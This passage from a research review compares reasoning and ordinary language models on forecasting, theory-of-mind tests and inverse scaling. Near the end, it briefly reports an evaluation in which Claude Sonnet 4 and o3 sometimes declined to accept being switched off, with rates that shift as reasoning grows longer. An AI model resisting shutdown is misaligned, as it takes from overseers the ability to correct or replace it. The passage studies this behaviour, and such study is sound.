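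*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) uses a standard formula to separate calibration from the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones: the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 landlords a 90% chance of making a repair and another 50 a 10% chance, and the actual repair rates are 80% and 20%. Reliability, the penalty for poor calibration, is 0.1², or 0.01. Resolution, the credit for telling the groups apart, is 0.3², or 0.09. Uncertainty is 0.25 because half of the landlords make the repair. The Brier score is therefore 0.17, and perfect calibration would improve it only to 0.16.

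### When the answer leaks

Waiting for events is slow, so researchers often ask a model about past events and try to restrict it to information from before a chosen date. If the outcome reaches the model anyway, which researchers call leakage, the test measures memory or search instead of forecasting.

Training data is one source of a model's forecasting accuracy. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4, without search, answered 69.2% of 120 questions correctly. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% after questions that opened before the end of its training data were removed. The two figures imply that it got about 83% of the removed questions right, presumably in part because it had read the outcomes.

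Search can also reveal information from after the forecast date. Even with a date limit, a search engine may return an old page that someone has since updated, and later events can affect which pages rank highest. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) used a language model to screen web pages for later information without showing it the question or the answer. The model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

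Even the choice of test questions can reveal an outcome. If a researcher collects settled questions in October, a question about whether a minister will resign by December has probably settled early because the minister resigned. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* by testing only on questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

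### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models the same questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, with summaries of relevant news. The questions date from the second half of 2024. Each model made five forecasts per question, and Lu scored the median. Two pairs allow a comparison within one developer's products:

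| Model | Brier score, 334 questions | Another 130 questions | First 334, as a film script |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (ordinary) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.184 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.135 | 0.138 | 0.199 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | 0.180 | 0.184 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.195 | 0.199 | 0.245 |

The reasoning model did better in OpenAI's pair and worse in DeepSeek's. More recent knowledge can't explain either result, because the models in each pair have the same training cutoff. The news summaries probably didn't reveal much about the outcomes either. Lu collected the news for the 130 questions on the day each one opened, and the scores hardly changed.

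But both differences are small. On the main set they are 0.019 and 0.015, and the standard error of each is about 0.017 if we treat the two scores in a pair as independent. The rankings also depend on the prompt, and both reversed when Lu asked for a film script in which two famous forecasters discuss the event afterward. These results don't show a reliable advantage for reasoning models, let alone one that comes from practice in mathematics.

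Early in the period, better models seemed to forecast better without special training. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) reported that newer generations beat older ones. Li and colleagues found no such improvement among recent Claude models when they asked them about 3,000 events on the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search. On the later events, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for always stating the overall frequency. Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than Opus 4.1. Leakage is unlikely to be hiding an improvement, because some of those events happened before the newer models' training cutoffs, which should have helped those models.

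Information seems to matter more than elaborate reasoning. Chi and colleagues had models build a graph of possible causes before answering. Without search, the models averaged 56.6% accuracy with the graph and 58.7% when they answered directly. With search but no graph, they averaged 68.8%.

### Experts and markets

Metaculus also paid ten people with strong forecasting records to answer 157 of the questions in Lu's main set, and neither they nor o3 has a clear lead. Lu reports that the experts far outperformed the models, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against o3's 0.1352, but this seems to compare the experts' median with o3's mean. A forecast of 85% for an event that happens scores exactly 0.0225, and a median hides occasional large errors. The experts' mean score was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's, although o3 answered more than twice as many questions. On the smaller set, the experts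 averaged 0.122 on 41 questions and o3 averaged 0.138 on 130.

ForecastBench, introduced by Ezra Karger and colleagues in 2024, compares people and models on a continually replaced set of questions. Some come from prediction markets, and others concern how regularly updated datasets will change. The benchmark averages the scores for the two groups so that the more numerous dataset questions don't dominate. In its early results, expert forecasters significantly outperformed the best language models, according to Nel's summary in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025). By 2026, Yuan, Alur and colleagues, in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, described forecasting systems that use language models and search as competitive with human experts. Their own ForecastBench experiments don't test that claim, because they only compare automatic methods with each other.

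Wang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison with prediction markets. They posed 287 questions as of July 1, 2026, on subjects such as economic statistics, elections and drug approvals. Eight models could search a news archive and the screened web, and choose what to read. The scores below use the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{BS})$, where $BS$ is the Brier score. Always forecasting a probability of 0.5 scores 50, and perfect forecasts score 100.

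| Model | Without search | With search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 58.4 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 58.0 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 2.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 51.8 | 1.5 |

Polymarket offered a matching contract for 54 of the questions. On these, six models scored within three points of the market price, and the best three scored slightly above it. Every model scored below the market without search. The agents' result with search is strong because Polymarket traders have money at stake. But the sample is small, and the GPT-6 models declined some political questions, so their results aren't fully comparable with those of the other models.

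Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in calibration. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored within a point of each other on the full set, but their calibration errors were 0.058 and 0.110, respectively. A tenant weighing the cost of a lawyer against the chance of winning needs an accurate probability, though either model could serve a tenant who asks only which outcome is more likely.

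Models that read more pages tended to gain more from search (a rank correlation of 0.83 across the eight models). The gain had little relation to a model's accuracy without search. Claude read less than one page per question, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek read the most and gained the most. Reading more may well have caused the larger gains, but Claude and the GPT-6 models ran in different software from the others, which could affect how much they read.

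Access to search didn't ensure good judgment, either. With search, forecasts on 41 questions went from worse than a constant 0.5 forecast to better, while forecasts on 11 went from better to worse. On another 76, they were worse with or without search. The models sometimes found relevant evidence but weighed it badly. In some cases, they trusted a specific launch date from social media over a newer official statement. In another, they followed published forecasts that all overestimated a film's opening, and treated the few dissenting forecasts as unlikely extremes.

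### Does more reasoning make forecasts overconfident?

A checker that rewards only the final answer gives a model no incentive to express uncertainty, because a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model presented it as certain or as a guess. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that such a reward can worsen calibration even as accuracy improves.

Nel's KalshiBench has 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, all settled in October or November 2025. GPT-5.2, running at its highest reasoning setting, had typical accuracy but the worst calibration error of five models, 0.395. This appears to support Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning hurts calibration, perhaps because a long argument reinforces the model's first guess.

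Much of that error may have a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the probability that the answer was "yes". In the published counts, GPT-5.2 answered "yes" only 69 times but gave "yes" a probability above 50% on 299 questions, so it was probably reporting confidence in its own answer. If it answered "no" with 95% confidence and the event didn't happen, the scoring would have treated 95% as the probability of "yes", giving a squared error of about 0.90 instead of 0.0025.

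| Model | Answered "yes" | Gave "yes" over 50% | Published ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 123 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 257 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% |
| Kimi-K2 | 81 | 222 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 299 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72 | 180 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% |

Four of the five models seem to have misread the instruction at least some of the time. Claude mostly followed it, which may be why it was the only one to do better than always forecasting the overall frequency. Average confidence is a safer measure, because Nel's figures count forecasts of 5% and 95% as equally confident. By that measure, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points, Qwen by 16 and Claude by less than 5.

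Nel's conclusion still has some support, because the three models that Nel lists as using extended or enhanced reasoning have the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. But they differ from the other two in many other ways, and Nel didn't test any model with its reasoning both on and off.

### Training on events that have already happened

Instead of hoping that practice on mathematics carries over, a developer can reward the forecasts themselves. Turtel and colleagues started with a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. They trained it on 10,000 Polymarket questions, and later on another 100,000 that a program had written. The reward was the Brier score with a minus sign. They tested on 1,265 later questions:

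| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, average of seven runs | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The training closed more than a third of the gap between the starting model and the market, so the starting model, which had already learned to reason at length, still had plenty of room to improve. The lead over o1 is less certain, because averaging several runs usually improves a forecast by itself and the other trained model's lead wasn't statistically significant.

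The update rule mattered too. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can teach a forecasting model to be overconfident. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and the model draws two forecasts, 0.9 and 1. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.01 and 0, so the forecast of 1 scores 0.01 higher. If it doesn't, they are −0.81 and −1, so the forecast of 1 scores 0.19 lower. If nine of ten such events happen, the forecast of 1 gains a total of 0.09 over the other and loses 0.19, so the model should learn to say 0.9. But the division turns every pair of rewards into +1 and −1, however far apart they were, so training favors 1 nine times and 0.9 only once.

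In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, standard GRPO put 39.3% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%. Without the division, the share was 7.9%.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. They wanted more questions than prediction markets supply, and ones that a model couldn't get right half the time by guessing. The model being trained gives a name and a probability $q$ that it is right. One part of the reward is $1-(1-q)^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one.

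This reward encourages honest probabilities but gives the model little incentive to attempt hard questions. If a model has a chance $q$ of being right and reports that probability, its average reward is $q^2$. At a 5% chance, that is only 0.0025, while reporting 0% yields 0 without any reasoning about the question. Chandak and colleagues therefore added a reward for accuracy. When they used the accuracy reward alone, calibration suffered.

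They also found that the model became worse at forecasting when they left in training questions whose wording gave away the answer, possibly because it had learned to look for hints. They report that, after training on cleaned questions, their 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on other benchmarks, so practice at forecasting seems to have taught it to state its confidence more accurately in general. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, note that a news-trained model of this kind has not yet been tested in an expert tournament or with real-money bets. They also warn that rewarding only outcomes may teach a model to forecast the usual frequency of similar events.

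*Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a small model trained to search and forecast beat the larger Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 to its 0.256 (lower is better). This win doesn't mean much, because both models did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. The fall in the trained model's calibration error, from 0.185 to 0.128, is more impressive.

Yuan and colleagues used past outcomes to train a smaller model to correct a larger model's forecasts. A forecaster that answers each question separately may give a candidate a better chance of winning by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, even though every win by 5% is also a win by 1%. For each question, the researchers generated related ones and had GPT-5.1 forecast them all using search. The smaller model then read the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised the probabilities. Its training rewarded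 accuracy on events with known outcomes and penalized contradictions between forecasts.

On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, this lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and reduced the measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score by 6.6%, so some of the benefit may come from making more forecasts. But when Yuan and colleagues removed the written reasoning and kept the probabilities, the improvement fell to 2.7%. GPT-5.1's reasoning evidently contained useful evidence that its forecasts didn't fully reflect, and the second model needed training on real outcomes to make better use of it. A language model without that training removed every contradiction when it reconciled the same forecasts, but made the Brier score 4% worse.

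## Understanding other people's beliefs and emotions

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. For example, a tenant with a broken boiler should consider what the landlord already knows before writing to him. If he thinks a plumber fixed it last week, an angry letter would be a mistake. Researchers mostly test theory of mind in language models with short stories and multiple-choice questions, so that a program can mark the answers.

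### Three different abilities

The classic test is a false-belief question. Suppose Ben puts his keys in a drawer and leaves the room, and Anna then moves them to a coat pocket. If asked where Ben will look for his keys, a model should answer "the drawer", because he didn't see Anna move them. A model that answers "the coat pocket" has given the keys' actual location instead of where Ben thinks they are.

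A second-order question concerns what one person believes about another person's belief. Suppose Ben did see Anna through the window. He will now look in the coat pocket, but if the question is where Anna thinks he will look, the correct answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know that he saw her. Some tests go up to the fourth order, with four people's beliefs inside one another.

These questions require little more than carefully tracking who believes what. A short program could record where the keys are, where Ben thinks they are and where Anna thinks Ben thinks they are, and update each belief only when the relevant person sees the keys move. This is much like solving a logic puzzle, so one might expect practice in mathematics to help.

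Predicting or judging behavior is a separate ability. It requires recognizing, without being told, that someone's belief matters, and knowing how people usually act. For example, whether a landlord is unreasonable to ignore a call depends partly on whether he thinks the boiler works.

Responding well to someone in distress, by contrast, is an open-ended task, because no rule determines the best reply. If a tenant writes at midnight that her apartment is freezing and she can't stop crying, the model could offer sympathy, ask whether she is safe or suggest an emergency repair service.

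### Tracking beliefs with and without long reasoning

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests. Hi-ToM has stories about people moving objects around, with questions about beliefs up to the fourth order. ToMATO has questions about what the speakers in a conversation think and feel, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states.

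| Ordinary → reasoning (% correct) | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning versions always did better on ToMBench and worse on ToMATO. The largest loss was on Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, where V3 scored 60.8% and R1 scored 19.6%. More reasoning effort also lowered o3's score on Hi-ToM, from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation hurts performance on complex social questions.

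The limit on response length may explain much of this. Where they could, Gong and colleagues capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 9,000 characters of English. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where the cap would cut a response off before it reached an answer. When Gong and colleagues stopped one distilled 32B model's reasoning at its third "wait" and made it answer, its Hi-ToM score rose from 57.1% to 70.1%, which fits either explanation. Counting the responses that ended without an answer would help decide between them.

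A model can also get different questions right with and without reasoning, which the averages don't show. Of 240 fourth-order questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly both with and without reasoning, 49 only with it and 39 only without it.

ToMBench never goes beyond first-order questions, so the cap should matter less there. These are the changes in percentage points for four of its categories:

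| Ordinary → reasoning | Belief | Emotion | Intention | Desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | +1.4 | +2.4 | +0.9 | +2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | +9.0 | +2.6 | +1.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, off → on | +17.7 | +2.8 | +1.1 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, off → on | +2.6 | +4.8 | −0.6 | −3.9 |
| **Average** | **+7.7** | **+3.2** | **+0.7** | **−0.4** |

Scores on belief questions improved most, as expected if reasoning mainly helps models keep track of who knows what, although Qwen3-8B accounts for more than half of the average gain. The gains on emotion questions were smaller but more consistent. They didn't carry over to ToMATO's emotion questions, where o3 gained 3.5 points, R1 and Qwen3-8B each lost nearly three points, and Qwen3-32B stayed the same.

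As with the earlier comparisons of finished models, none of these pairs isolates practice in mathematics.

*PerSo* (2026), a test based on persuasion, found that turning on reasoning had mixed effects in three sizes of Qwen-3.5. Scores on belief fell by 1.5 to 2.5 points at every size, and the middle model's score on intent fell from 73.75% to 66.5%. Reasoning helped the two larger models where the text was more ambiguous, which leaves more to work out than a conversation in which people state their beliefs openly.

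### Assuming that people are mistaken

A model can do well on false-belief questions just by expecting everyone to be wrong. Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, checked for this with reworded stories in which some characters hold false beliefs and others hold true ones:

| Model | False belief | True belief | All questions |
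|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked to think step by step | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5 | 38.5 | 64.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 |

With more reasoning effort, o3-mini answered nearly every false-belief question correctly, but its overall score didn't change because it got so many of the easier true-belief questions wrong. It seems to have become more inclined to assume that someone held a false belief without getting better at telling who did. But o1's true-belief score rose from 37.0% to 49.0% with more effort.

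*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) reports a similar error. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase while Adu is at school. Adu should see the flower as soon as he returns. None of the tested models got this right, and Claude wrote in its reasoning that the story was "a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail because they can't picture the room, but overuse of a familiar pattern would also explain the error.

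Reasoning did help Claude with other altered stories, raising its score from 7 to 10 out of 14. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude said that Jake would believe the box contained shoes, but it corrected itself when asked why. De Haan and colleagues argue that reasoning makes an existing ability more reliable rather than adding a new one. The test was small, but the corrected answer suggests that Claude already had the ability.

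An ordinary model can get much of the same benefit from a prompt. The FANToM benchmark asks models about conversations that people join and leave, and its strictest score gives credit only when a model answers every question about a conversation correctly. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score rose from 11.1% to 40.7% when they asked it to think step by step. R1 scored 37.9%, and o1 scored between 28.3% and 37.9%, depending on reasoning effort. The test used only 64 conversations, too few to rank the reasoning models against the prompted GPT-4o given differences this small.

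Kim and colleagues also designed thought-tracing, a procedure in which a model writes several guesses about what a person is thinking and weights each by how well it explains the person's next action. Suppose the two guesses are that the landlord missed the tenant's email and that he is avoiding the expense, and he then greets her cheerfully without mentioning the boiler. If the model gives that behavior a 90% chance under the first guess and a 30% chance under the second, the weights become 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 and 0.3/1.2 = 0.25.

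With this procedure, GPT-4o scored 76.0% on the reworded stories, slightly above o1's best score. Its score was 16.2 points lower without the step of working out what the person could perceive. A method suited to the task therefore helped at least as much on these stories as general reasoning training.

### From a belief to a prediction

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models use what they know about a person's beliefs. In one story, a can of Pringles contains moldy chips, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mold, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mold, and whether paying was reasonable. The test has 1,147 such stories, and guessing would score 50%.

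| Model | Awareness | Behavior | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4.5 (preview) | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| o1 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |

Nearly all the larger models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mold, but many still rated her behavior unreasonable. The reasoning models in the table scored higher on judgment, though they differ from the other models in many other ways. Running o1 at high effort raised its behavior and judgment scores by only about a point each.

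The awareness scores probably overstate the models' ability. Every story is about someone who doesn't know the important fact, so a model that habitually answers "no" will do well. A Llama model with one billion parameters scored 91.8%, while the three-billion version scored 62.1%. The correct answer to the judgment question is always "reasonable", so a habit of answering one way could distort those scores too.

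Another experiment gives better evidence that models fail to apply information they can produce themselves. When Gu and colleagues included a model's own answer about a character's awareness in the prompt, GPT-4o's behavior score rose to 82.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's judgment score rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning helped less, raising those scores to 62.8% and 39.4%. In one example, Emily's neighbor sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o gave careful reasoning for its prediction that the neighbor would call animal control, but didn't consider whether the neighbor knew about the snake.

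This fits the view that reasoning training changes how often a model uses an approach. More reasoning steps help only if one of them concerns what the person knows. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) proposes to train this step directly by having a model write if-then rules that link what people perceive to what they believe and do.

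### Training on theory-of-mind questions

*Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; project name ToM-RL) used reinforcement learning with a checker on 3,200 questions about stories. The training questions went up to the third order, but a 7B Qwen model also improved on fourth-order questions, from 28.8% to 82.8%.

The gains also persisted when the wording changed. On another set of stories, the model's score rose 32 points with the original text and 29 points with a version rewritten in more natural prose. The gains did not extend to mathematics, where its score stayed about the same.

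But the model didn't need to reason about minds to do this well. A copy trained only to reproduce the correct answers, without reasoning, scored 94.0% on the fourth-order questions and slightly beat the other copy on the rewritten stories. In a smaller model, reinforcement learning cut the average response length by 88% and nearly doubled accuracy on Hi-ToM. Lu and colleagues conclude that models may be able to solve these tests without following each person's beliefs step by step.

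Models improved less on question formats they had not been trained on. In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7B model on FANToM's yes-or-no questions, and its score on them rose from 27.0% to 91.5%. When asked to list the characters who knew a fact or could answer a question, the best of their seven trained models scored 45.9%, up from 43.0% before training. On OpenToM, a separate set of stories, the trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2%.

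Their model trained on Hi-ToM also did best on the questions that should have been hardest. It scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which it had never practiced. A story that Gong and colleagues reproduce suggests how this could happen. Five people are in a room with a pepper:

1. Sophia moves the pepper to a blue bottle and leaves.
2. Jacob leaves.
3. Lily moves the pepper to a green pantry and leaves.
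4. Lucas leaves.
5. Alexander moves the pepper to a blue suitcase and leaves.

A first-order question about this story has three possible answers, depending on which person it names. A fourth-order question that names four different people must include Sophia or Jacob, who both left while the pepper was in the blue bottle, so the answer is always the blue bottle. Other stories are more complicated, and some include lies, but a model could do well on the "hard" questions by favoring an early location.

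These results strongly support the objection that models can do well on such benchmarks by keeping track of a story's details, or even by using a shortcut that avoids doing so. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) found that shortcuts alone can be enough to reach up to 99% accuracy on some tasks. But on four datasets without shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning beat imitation, and it beat reinforcement learning without reasoning by 7% on average. Reasoning can therefore help with belief questions when a model is trained on them directly and can't rely on a shortcut.

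### Conversation and distress

Training on conversation requires a different reward, because a conversation can fail even after a tactful remark. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) assigns credit to individual remarks and combines several criteria for good social behavior. It reports state-of-the-art results on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which language models play characters with their own goals. This is evidence that direct social training works in simulated conversations, but not that practice in mathematics would have the same effect.

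Research on empathy also separates understanding a feeling (cognitive empathy) from sharing it (affective empathy). *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) gave models standard psychological tests and found that they did well on cognitive empathy but scored well below people on affective empathy. A model that scores low on affective empathy may still give good support, since a person in distress may care more about what the reply says. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats perception, cognition and interaction as separate parts of emotional intelligence.

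Kim and colleagues asked 510 online participants to answer 600 multiple-choice questions from BigToM, another story benchmark, and kept only the 249 on which more than 90% agreed. This filtering makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it removes the cases where reasonable people differ, which often require the most judgment.

None of the comparisons between reasoning and ordinary models described here included human ratings of replies to someone in distress. A direct test would be to train one copy of a model on mathematics and another on supportive conversation, then have people talk to both copies and the original without knowing which is which.

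## When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Turning on reasoning lowered some scores on clinical records and on stories about people's beliefs, and it may have made some forecasts overconfident. The cleanest of those comparisons varied only how much a model wrote before answering. Users often have the same choice, because many products let them turn thinking on or off or pick a level of effort. A tenant asking about a lease therefore can't safely assume that the highest level will give the best answer.

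### Two results from 2024

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers between prompts that asked for a chain of thought and prompts that asked for the answer directly. The chain of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

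Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain from chain of thought came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response. They concluded that a chain of thought mostly helps a model carry out calculations, which a separate program can do better.

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for cases where reasoning makes models less accurate. They adapted six tasks from psychology on which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. In one, the model is given 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and has to decide whether a new string follows them too. GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% with a chain of thought. Guessing would score 50%. The paper's headline figure, a drop of 36.3 points, is less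 informative because it compares o1-preview with GPT-4o answering directly, and those two models differ in their training as well as in how long they reason.

In another task, the model sorts ten vehicles into two classes over repeated passes through the list, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the class 80% of the time, but each vehicle has a unique license plate, so the model only has to remember which plate goes with which class. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes when it answered directly and 12.5 with a chain of thought. Its reasoning kept returning to the 80% rule, and it got stuck at about eight of ten vehicles correct. When Liu and colleagues told it to match license plates, the disadvantage disappeared, so the model could reason its way to the right answer but used the wrong strategy by default.

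A chain of thought clearly reduced performance on three of the six tasks and had mixed results on the other three. One of those was to choose the best of four apartments, given 80 facts about each. People do badly at this when they deliberate, probably because they can't keep so many facts in mind, but a model has the whole list in its context. With a chain of thought, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 62% to 72% on choices of medium difficulty, while GPT-4o barely changed. GPT-4o had rated every fact from −5 to 5 to produce the answer key, so the task was largely adding up ratings, even though it sounds close to the judgment a tenant needs.

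### Newer models

The dividing line Sprague and colleagues drew is now less clear. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, rose from 20.1% with no reasoning to 41.4% with an average of 477 reasoning tokens. On FRAMES, where most questions combine several facts, it rose from 14.6% to 64.9%. Some of that gain may come from GPT-5 attempting more questions. Without reasoning, its correct answers and hallucinations added up to only 25% on FRAMES, so it presumably declined to answer most of the rest.

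Longer reasoning still hurts on some simple tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how models handle individual characters, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognizing palindromes with thinking on. Thinking made almost no difference for Gemma4-31B. *SyntaxBench* attributes the losses to more variation in the form of the answers, so they may have little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

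*BrainBench* (2026) tested the common sense of Claude Opus 4.6 and other models. Extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means in a social situation, because it gave the model a chance to reconsider an overly literal reading. But it hurt on some trick questions about wording and everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. All of these questions test common sense, so whether a task involves mathematics is a poor guide to whether longer reasoning will help.

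### A question with irrelevant numbers

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which a model does worse the longer it reasons, a pattern called inverse scaling. Several of these researchers work at Anthropic, and the models they tested include Anthropic's Claude models. In the simplest tasks, the prompt mentions two objects and adds some distracting material, and the model has to say how many objects there are.

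In one of these questions, you have a board game and a video game. There is a 13% chance that they came from abroad, and a 61% chance that the board game was a gift from your friend and the video game from your friend's friend. Your friend thinks it very unlikely that you have more than 38 games, and very likely that the number is divisible by 2. How many games do you have?

The correct answer is 2, which Claude Opus 4 gave without extended reasoning. With a budget of 16,384 reasoning tokens, it answered 26. Its chain of thought reached 2 more than once, but each time it returned to the purpose of the percentages. Eventually it multiplied 13 by 2. The result is even and below 38, so it met both of the friend's conditions, but nothing in the question gives a reason to multiply.

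Most of the numbers in a competition mathematics problem matter, so trying to use every number is a good habit there. Training on mathematics could plausibly have caused the error, but Gema and colleagues didn't compare models with and without that training.

Across 2,500 questions of this type, longer reasoning lowered Opus 4's accuracy from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. When the distracting material was Python code, accuracy fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini stayed near 100% on the numerical version however long they reasoned.

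A related set of questions imitates famous puzzles. One, based on the Birthday Paradox, gives the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, but the task is to say how many rooms there are. Models recognized the puzzle and applied its complicated solution instead of answering "one". o3 did better when there were more distractors, apparently because the distractors made the puzzle harder to recognize. Claude made a similar mistake with the story about Adu's flower, which it took for a standard false-belief test.

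#### Giving minor considerations too much weight

In the task closest to ordinary judgment, a model predicts a student's grade from a few facts about the student's daily life. Study time is by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, exercised for 9 and had a grade of 7.3 out of 10. Claude Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a short chain of thought and 5 with a long one. It gave more weight to the exercise and lack of sleep as it reasoned longer.

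Across 500 students, the model's grade predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress as its reasoning grew longer. Sleep and stress are sensible things to consider, so this kind of error would be hard to notice in advice about a lease. Adding 8 or 16 other students and their grades to the prompt removed the effect for every model except o3-mini, because the examples gave the models something to check their reasoning against.

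Longer reasoning can also change a model's answers to questions that have no correct answer. One set of 953 questions tests whether a model will accept being switched off, for example to make way for a better assistant. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the answer that accepted this 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. For o3, the share rose slightly with more reasoning, from 72% to 76%.

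These failures occur in a narrower range of tasks than the examples may suggest. Longer reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy in ordinary grade-school arithmetic, even with irrelevant details added, although the models wrote fewer than 1,000 reasoning tokens on those problems. Distractors about philosophy or cognitive biases lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points, so a distractor probably has to look like part of a calculation to do much harm. Gema and colleagues also designed their main tasks to produce failures, so the results don't show how often longer reasoning makes answers worse in everyday use.

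### Length a model chooses and length a researcher imposes

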